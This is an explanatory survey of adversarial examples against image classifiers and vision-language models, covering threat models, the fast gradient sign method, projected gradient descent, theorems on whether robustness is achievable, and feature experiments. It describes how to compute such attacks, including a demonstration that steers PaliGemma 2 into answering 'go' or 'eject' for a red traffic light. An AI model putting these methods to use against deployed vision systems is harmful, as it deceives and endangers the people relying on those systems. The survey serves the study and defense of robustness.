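# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and vision-language models, and why no defense has settled the problem

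## What an adversarial example is and how one is computed

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer or one the attacker chose. In the standard illustration, an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of categories) correctly labels a photograph of a panda. A researcher then adds a pattern too faint for a viewer to notice, and the classifier labels the result a gibbon with high confidence.

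NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, classifies such attacks as "evasion" attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself.

Researchers found the weakness in image classifiers in 2013, and newer kinds of model share it, including vision-language models (VLMs), which relate images to text and mostly answer in words. Developers use VLMs to interpret graphs, process camera feeds and operate desktop software, according to NVIDIA's developer guide *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*. Some of the images these models receive come from unvetted outsiders.

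### The model as a function

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, which makes 150,528 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a score for each category. The category with the highest score becomes the label.

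A convolutional network, the type of classifier in most of the early work, computes the scores in layers. The first layer slides small grids of weights across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products, so a large sum marks a pattern such as an edge, and it sets negative sums to zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on up to the scores. With $\phi_k$ for the $k$-th layer and $W_k$ for its weights, the whole network is a chain of functions:

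$$\phi(x) = \phi_K(\phi_{K-1}(\dots \phi_1(x; W_1) \dots; W_{K-1}); W_K)$$

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training uses backpropagation to compute how steeply the loss rises or falls with each weight. Backpropagation can also do the same for each pixel value, and most of the attacks below depend on that.

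A VLM has more components than a classifier, but its output is still a function of the pixels. Its vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and a projection step converts these into the format the language model uses for tokens (pieces of text). The language model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. In PaliGemma 2, the open model in NVIDIA's guide, the encoder is SigLIP and the language model is Gemma 2. SigLIP is related to CLIP, a family of encoders trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Many other models reuse CLIP encoders.

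### What the attacker may change, know and want

A claim that a model resists attack means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker without limits can always replace the image of the panda with one of a real gibbon.

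In the usual notation, given in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), $C(x)$ is the label the classifier gives image $x$, and $y$ is the true label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the adversarial image $x^{adv}$ gets any wrong label, $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gets the label the attacker chose, $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$. Targeted attacks are usually harder. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so it measures different things for the two kinds of attack.

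An attacker's capabilities are usually expressed as a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed under some measure of distance. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) sets out the common measures. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change all 150,528 values, but none by more than 8 brightness levels. The ℓ2 distance is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the attacker may make large changes in a few places or tiny ones everywhere. The ℓ0 distance is the number of values changed. Distances under different measures can't be compared directly. For example, changing every value by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 12.2 from the original image.

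These budgets are popular because they are exact, but they are not necessarily realistic. Carlini and colleagues call the ℓp threat model, the general name for this family of distances, "highly limited". They defend it by arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. That argument is convincing for attackers with more freedom than the budget allows, but less obvious for attackers with less freedom. NVIDIA points out that attackers in practice rarely control every pixel of an image, though they often don't need their changes to be invisible either.

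A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute anything the owner can. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and can at most send the model queries and read its answers. NIST also recognises gray-box attacks, where the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights. Black-box attackers can exploit transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example computed on one model to work on others.

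Researchers study white-box attacks even though real services keep their weights private. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that says to assume the opponent knows how the system works, because designs leak. A model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the particular defense, since a defense that stops an off-the-shelf attack may still fail against one designed for it.

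A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published models built to resist attack. Their clean accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ranges from 50 to 84%, and their robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 ranges from 26 to 64%.

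Clean accuracy is a simple average over test images, but robust accuracy depends on the worst point within the budget around each image, and nobody can search all of those points. Researchers instead report accuracy against the attacks they ran, so the true figure on the same images may be lower but can't be higher. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark of defended models, tries to limit this overestimation by running AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, on the models it evaluates. An earlier large-scale study had found that AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original publications reported in almost all cases. The maintainers still invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, in case AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of a new defense.

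### The discovery

People were fooling classifiers on purpose well before deep learning. Serban and colleagues date the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by editing the messages. Lowd and Meek later did the same.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) took the first step toward the modern attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They treated evasion as an optimization problem in which the attacker lowers the classifier's "malicious" score as far as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original input. They solved it with gradient descent, repeatedly stepping in the direction in which the score falls fastest. In a small demonstration, they altered an image of a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labeled it a 7.

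Their main test was on a detector of malicious PDF files that works by counting keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a file past a linear detector. Attackers who did not know the detector's parameters and trained a substitute on just 100 files did only slightly worse.

Neural networks at first looked much safer in this test because the attack was too weak to find evasions that existed. The networks' score was nearly flat around most malicious files, so gradient descent had almost no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the files toward typical harmless ones, the search continued and the networks failed far more often.

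Later in 2013 came the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes a network $f$ assign a chosen label $l$ to an image $x$:

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image with $m$ pixel values. An exact solution is infeasible to compute for a deep network, so they approximated one with a standard numerical optimizer. They report finding a visually near-identical adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They altered photographs of different things so that AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled them all "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two brightness levels out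 of 255.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether random noise would fool a network as easily as adversarial changes do. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than sixteen times as strong, made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail completely on a small change in the right direction. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial images form "pockets" that are very rare but scattered so densely that one lies near almost every ordinary image. They said they did not understand how often these pockets occur.

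"Intriguing properties of neural networks" gives an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product over all eight layers is close to 800,000. As the paper stresses, a large product doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small one would have ruled them out.

### Why a tiny change can matter

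Within a year, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that even a linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, so strange pockets aren't needed to explain them.

In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $w^\top x$, so adding a change $\eta$ to the image adds $w^\top \eta$ to the score. If no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker raises the score the most by adding $\epsilon$ to every value with a positive weight and subtracting $\epsilon$ from every value with a negative weight, that is, $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ pixel values and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel value stays the same.

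Some numbers make this concrete. Let the image have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, let every weight have size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and let ε be 8/255, or about 0.0314. The aligned change moves the score by

$$0.0314 \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 4.7$$

Now change every pixel by the same amount but choose each direction by tossing a coin. The pushes mostly cancel. The average effect is zero, and one standard deviation is

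$$0.0314 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.012$$

The two images are equally far from the original under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances, but the aligned change moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random one, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of values in the image. Suppose the score is the log-odds of "panda" in a two-way choice, and the model initially gives "panda" a probability of 98%. The aligned change lowers that probability to about 30%, while a typical random change shifts it by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Testing with random noise would therefore wrongly suggest that the model is extremely stable.

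The square root in this example applies to linear classifiers in general. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that their tolerance for random noise exceeds their tolerance for adversarial change by a factor of that order. It also considers an attacker who can change the image only along a randomly chosen set of directions, amounting to 1% of the total. That attacker needs a change only about ten times as large as an unrestricted attacker does, which in a complex image may still be too small to see. An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), calculated that in a case with 2,500 dimensions, the linear classifier was at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to adversarial noise.

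Deep networks are not linear, of course. Goodfellow and colleagues held that they are close enough, since designers choose components that behave almost linearly in order to make training easier. To attack a network, they replaced the weights $w$ with the slope of the loss at the image in question:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the true label. The sign of each entry in the gradient $\nabla_x J$ indicates whether raising that pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The method ignores the size of each entry and multiplies its sign by ε, so every pixel value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one pass of backpropagation and one step.

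The method is crude but works well. A step of ε = 0.007, about the smallest that an 8-bit image file can record, changed the panda's label to gibbon. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a network that was nearly perfect on clean images misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, but these digits are almost pure black and white, and people still read them easily. For a linear model that distinguishes 3s from 7s, the method is exact, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

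The success of the attack made the linear explanation popular, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described it as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested it on deep networks by tracing exactly where they bend between an image and its adversarial version. If the explanation were right, the two images should lie in the same linear region. They did not, and the networks bent more often along the attack direction than along random ones. The arithmetic above is still correct for linear models and shows how small changes can add up in any input with many dimensions, but it can't fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks.

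### Many small steps

If the function bends along the way, one big step in the initial direction will often miss. The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in the field, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

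The expression inside the large brackets is the one-step attack with a small step size $\alpha$ in place of the full budget. $L$ is the loss, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the allowed region around the original image $x$.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel value to stay within the budget of its original value. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. If every step raises the value, it reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient changes sign partway through, the value starts to fall, a change of direction that the one-step attack cannot make. A targeted attack lowers the loss for the desired label instead of raising it for the true one. Biggio and colleagues had already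 used the same cycle of step and projection in 2013.

The loss surface has many peaks, so PGD could easily get stuck on a low one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points within the budget around each of several images. The runs ended on different peaks of very similar height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, and then trained networks on the examples it produces, a defense known as adversarial training. The experiments support the conjecture but don't prove it, and the researchers acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist. PGD also needs a usable slope to follow, as the PDF detectors show.

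Attacking a VLM requires almost no change to the method. In NVIDIA's demonstration, PaliGemma 2 received a picture of a red traffic light with the fixed question "should I stop or go?" The attacker had the model's weights but could change only the image, and used PGD to raise the language model's score for the token "go" relative to its score for "stop". After 4 steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. By step 8, "go" was ahead by 13.3 to 9.1, and by step 20 it led by 13.7 to 5.6. The same procedure also made the model answer "eject", which the designer of a stop-or-go system would have had no reason to expect. This example covers one picture and one open model, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, but it shows that putting a language model after the image encoder doesn't block the gradient from reaching the image.

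### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied in several ways whether this weakness can be eliminated. Mathematicians have asked whether any classifier could avoid it, and their theorems apply only where their assumptions about images hold. Experimenters have examined what networks respond to in a picture and whether people respond to the same things, which bears on why the weakness exists. Security researchers have attacked published defenses again, using knowledge of how they work, to see which claims hold up.

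Adversarial training has survived that treatment better than most defenses, so it is useful to measure how much robust accuracy it adds and what drawbacks come with it. Other researchers avoid the guesswork of attacks by proving a certified radius for a given model and image, which is a size of change below which the model's answer stays the same.

Laboratory attacks on open vision-language models (VLMs) show what an attacker can do with access to the weights. Trials on commercial models test how well such attacks work without that access. Tests with printed patches, vehicles and software agents add cameras, changing light and an attacker who controls only part of the scene. Only the record of real attacks provides evidence of whether criminals use adversarial examples when easier methods are available.

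## What mathematical theorems say about whether vulnerability can be avoided

A theorem can cover classifiers that nobody has built yet, which no experiment can do. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classification algorithm is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists; one exists, but finding it takes too much training data; one exists, but finding it takes too much computation; or researchers haven't found the right algorithm yet.

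Theorists have tried to establish each of these except the last. Nobody can write down the probability distribution of natural photographs, so theorists work with simplified data they define themselves, such as points on a sphere. How much a theorem matters in practice depends on how closely photographs resemble those data.

### Concentration of measure

Most arguments that no robust classifier exists use concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. In such a distribution, any region that isn't extremely improbable lies close to almost every point. So unless a classifier's errors are extremely rare, almost every input is close to a misclassified one.

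The Gaussian case is the easiest to calculate. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in an image is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Such an image is pure static, and its length (its ℓ2 distance from the origin) is typically about √150,528, or 388. Suppose also that a classifier gets 1% of these images wrong. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the errors are farthest from the other images when they all lie beyond a flat boundary. A normal variable exceeds 2.33 in 1% of draws, so the boundary can be where the first value equals 2.33. Half of all images have a first value above 0, which puts them within 2.33 units of the errors. No other arrangement leaves fewer images that close to an error, so an attacker can turn at least half of all images into errors by moving each one at most 0.6% of the typical length.

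Reducing the error rate ten-million-fold, to one in a billion, increases the distance to only 6.0 units, which makes the classifier about 2.6 times as robust.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the inequality to real photographs by adding Gaussian noise, so that the noisy copies of each photograph form a Gaussian cloud around it. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, each made up of 3,072 values, in ten categories. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves such an image a distance of 5.54. If a classifier misclassifies 1% of a photograph's noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an image it misclassifies.

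This holds for any classifier, but only for the noisy copies, not for the clean photograph at the center of the cloud. For the clean photograph, the distance of 0.23 is exact only if the classifier is linear. Ford and colleagues therefore measured how far clean images were from the nearest error that PGD could find, and the distances were mostly close to the linear prediction. For example, one ImageNet network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. The linear formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246 from the clean panda, and PGD found one at 0.189. A classifier could avoid these nearby errors by making almost no errors on noisy images, but that is also hard. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images still misclassified 22.5% of noisy test images.

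Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task where they could define the data exactly. The classifier sees a point in 500 dimensions and has to decide whether it lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same center. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. Yet a version of PGD that stays on the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any model with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order

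$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, the source of the 2.33 above.

The theorem does not constrain a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with quadratic units on a constant supply of new points, and it learned the perfect rule and had no adversarial examples. Bubeck and colleagues point out that measuring a point's distance from the center also solves the task robustly. Other theorems apply even to perfect classifiers, as *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains, but in those cases the classes themselves lie too close together.

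Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether a similar limit could explain the errors on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So the geometry of the digits would allow a classifier with about the same accuracy to be around five times as robust. Unlike points on a sphere, digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, so errors at the far end of one of those few directions are far from most digits.

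### From spheres to images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, moved from spheres to the cube of all possible images with values between 0 and 1. Their theorem covers any classifier and any class to which it assigns at most half of the cube. Let $U$ be the highest probability density of that class, which equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over the cube. A random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

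$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

With $U = 1$ and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. A distance of 1 is very small compared with the cube's diagonal of 388, so if photographs were spread evenly over the cube, nearly all of them would be vulnerable to very small changes.

Real images aren't spread evenly through the cube, and the theorem is extremely sensitive to this. Suppose a class fills a smaller cube in which each value covers only half of its range. Then $U$ is 2 to the power of 150,528, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 129. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 12.2. For the formula to guarantee anything at that distance, each value would have to cover about 99.4% of its range. Neighboring pixels in real photographs are usually similar, so the images occupy a far smaller part of the cube than this would require. Shafahi and colleagues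 accept that highly concentrated classes can be relatively safe. They conclude that the exact limits for real images are impossible to know, though they suspect these limits are worse than intuition suggests.

The theorem is also weak for ℓ∞ budgets, which most experiments use. For example, if a classifier looks at only one pixel value and cuts the cube in half at 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can cross the cut only from within 0.031 of it, a region that makes up about 6% of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues note that examples like this nearly match their bound, so a better proof wouldn't strengthen it much.

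Shafahi and colleagues showed that, contrary to a popular belief, more pixels do not inherently make a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels, and proved that the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of $b$. The image's ℓ2 norm grows by the same factor, so the required change stays the same relative to the image. Enlarged digits with 3,136 values were also much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater complexity of the photographs.

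*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) raises another objection to concentration arguments. The natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of everything a network assigns to that class, and they may all be far from the class's boundary. The paper's own explanation covers attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. Many networks are linear within small regions of the input space, and in each region an attacker who controls about $m$ pixels can adjust the scores of $m$ classes freely. The attacker can keep changing the same pixels across regions, so the number of changed pixels stays near $m$. On MNIST, which has ten classes, Shamir and colleagues could turn a digit into any other by changing the same 11 pixels. But the argument assumes that pixel values have no upper or lower limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images.

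Recent work has clarified, but not settled, how far the theorems apply to real photographs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calls a distribution localized if almost all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. The assumptions of the concentration theorems fail for localized data, and theory alone can't determine whether adversarial examples are inevitable. Localization doesn't guarantee robustness, since two localized classes can still lie close together. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) extends the isoperimetric approach to convolutional networks with random weights, but leaves open what training changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, considers whether concentration explains adversarial examples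 in practice and answers "likely not by itself".

Human vision is the main reason to doubt that impossibility theorems apply to photographs. People recognize objects with few errors, and the changes that fool networks mostly don't fool them. Bubeck and colleagues use this to question a theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, in which a smooth function generates each image from a list of Gaussian random numbers. Under the theorem, no classifier can withstand small changes to those numbers, but how much the image changes depends on how sensitive the function is. If people are robust, the function for real photographs may be so sensitive that the theorem guarantees only attacks that visibly change the image. This evidence isn't proof, because people do make mistakes, and nobody can run a white-box attack on a person, so human vision may have more weaknesses than anyone has found. Still, it suggests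 that a far more robust classifier of photographs is possible, and proofs about spheres and cubes don't rule one out.

### Accuracy against robustness

Even if a robust classifier exists, it may have to be less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple constructed problem in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features are each normally distributed, with standard deviation 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero.

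In an example with 10,000 weak features, each has a mean of 0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same means but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the strong one is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

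If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, they can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, however a classifier combines the features in this example, its robust accuracy is at most $19\delta$ if its clean accuracy is $1-\delta$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

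The strong feature misleads in 5% of cases. A classifier with a total error of 1% must get at least 80% of those cases right, which it can do only by following the weak features when they conflict with the strong one. The attacker can make the other 95% of cases look exactly like misleading cases with the opposite label. The classifier then follows the weak features there too, so it gets at most 20% of them right, which is 19% of all cases.

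More training data can't remove this conflict, because it comes from the features themselves. The model may also explain why adversarial examples transfer from one classifier to another. Classifiers trained separately on this problem will all learn to use the weak features, so the same shift fools all of them.

The conflict depends on the assumption that the robust feature is right only 95% of the time, and would disappear if the feature were always right. For photographs, the equivalent assumption is that no robust feature identifies objects almost perfectly, and human vision again gives some reason to doubt that. Tsipras and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that people score lower than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's networks may still get some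 of their accuracy from brittle features and lose it when robust training removes them. Adversarially trained networks do lose clean accuracy, which fits the model, but a shortage of data or parameters could cause the same loss.

### More data and larger models

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In their main model, the two classes are Gaussian distributions centered at opposite points in $d$ dimensions. The coordinates of each center are typically about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate is much larger, on the order of $d^{1/4}$.

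One labeled example is enough to reach 99% clean accuracy here. The classifier can use the example as its weights, because the noise mostly cancels when it adds up thousands of coordinates. This classifier fails under attack because the damage grows with the sum of the absolute weights, as it does for any linear classifier, and noise makes up most of that sum. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and the attack stops working once $n$ reaches roughly $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, ignoring constants. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With substantially fewer examples, the robust error is close to 50%, which a classifier could match by always giving the same answer.

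A different kind of noise can remove the need for extra examples. If every coordinate is +1 or −1 and the noise flips some of them, a classifier can first round each coordinate to the nearer value, which erases any small shift. MNIST digits, which are mostly pure black and white, resemble this model, and networks have become much more robust on MNIST than on photographs. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network could fit its training images almost perfectly even under attack, yet classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, as one would expect if it had too little training data.

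However, learning a robust classifier probably doesn't require an infeasible amount of data. Bubeck and colleagues proved that if a robust classifier exists among $N$ candidates, the number of examples needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of $N$. So even $2^d$ candidates require a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. But their method searches through all the candidates, which may take exponential time.

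Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, looked at the number of parameters instead. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a model's output and the change in the input that causes it. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

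$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model with about $n$ parameters can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant is then of order $\sqrt{d}$. To keep the Lipschitz constant from growing with $d$, the model needs about $nd$ parameters.

The proof uses concentration again. A smooth function is nearly constant over most of a high-dimensional data distribution, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. For one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the chance of fitting all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges into the law.

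Bubeck and Sellke used the law to estimate that a robust ImageNet model needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had between 100 million and 1 billion. They call this discussion "highly speculative". ImageNet has about 14 million images with roughly 200,000 values each, so taking $nd$ literally would give nearly 3 trillion parameters. To get the lower estimate, they assumed that the images vary in a space with a couple of orders of magnitude fewer dimensions. A similar calculation for MNIST predicts 1 to 10 million parameters, while robust networks appeared between 200,000 and 3 million in experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

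The law does not apply to a network whose training stops before it fits the noise in its labels. It also assumes that the data concentrate the way a Gaussian does. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may then be enough for robustness.

Work published in 2026 has mostly extended the law of robustness to more kinds of model. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends it from numerical predictions to classifiers, where fitting the training data stably again requires about $nd$ parameters. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) considers networks whose weights can be any size, a case Bubeck and Sellke left open because their proof needs a limit on weight size. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists a further extension to loss functions commonly used for classifiers.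 These results are all lower limits on network size, so they can show that a network is too small to be robust under their assumptions, but a network that is large enough may still be fragile.

### Classifiers that are hard to find

The remaining possibility is that a robust classifier exists and the data suffice to identify it, but no practical algorithm can find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved a version of this for a task they constructed.

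Their proof covers algorithms that learn only from statistical queries. Such an algorithm queries averages over the data, such as how often a pattern occurs with a certain label, and receives answers with a small error, without access to individual examples. Most standard learning methods fit this description, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks.

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which the data look Gaussian in almost every direction, but the two classes are well separated in a few hidden directions. Someone who knew those directions could classify robustly even against large changes to the inputs. But each class's averages along the hidden directions nearly match those of a Gaussian, so queries about averages reveal almost nothing about where to look. They proved that the number of such queries needed to find a robust classifier grows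 exponentially with the dimension, even if the answers are extremely precise. A simple linear rule is easy to learn and classifies the same data accurately as long as nobody attacks it.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened both parts of the earlier result. The robust classifier in its task tolerates changes about as large as the examples themselves, and the proof that such a classifier is hard to learn relies on a standard cryptographic assumption instead of restricting learning algorithms to statistical queries.

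These theorems prove that such tasks exist, and researchers designed those tasks to be hard. Nobody has shown that the information a robust classifier needs is comparably hidden in photographs, and it would be odd if it were, since people recognize objects by visible shapes and parts. But human vision is weaker evidence against applying these theorems to photographs than it is against the impossibility theorems. It suggests that a robust classifier of photographs exists, though current training methods might still be unable to produce one.

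## Experiments on what networks respond to, and comparisons with human vision

To find out which patterns a network uses in photographs, rather than in the simplified data that theorems cover, experimenters can change the training images and test what a new network learns from them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* to test the idea behind Tsipras and colleagues' model, that accurate classifiers rely on predictive patterns an attacker can easily reverse.

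They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1 and features that average zero, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

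A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only correlation with the label, so it doesn't favor ears or a tail over an equally predictive pattern that people can't see.

Ilyas and colleagues study a setting with two Gaussian classes and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between the attacker's budget, which is in raw units, and the classifier's measure of distance, which is in effect in standard deviations. If a feature averages +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the classes are four standard deviations apart. An accurate classifier therefore relies heavily on the feature, but a change of only 0.2 moves one class onto the other.

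### Training on wrong labels

Their main experiment started with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class and used PGD to push the image toward it. They limited the change to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per value if spread evenly, so a picture of a bird still looked like a bird. They then relabeled each image as its target class, trained a new network on the altered images alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

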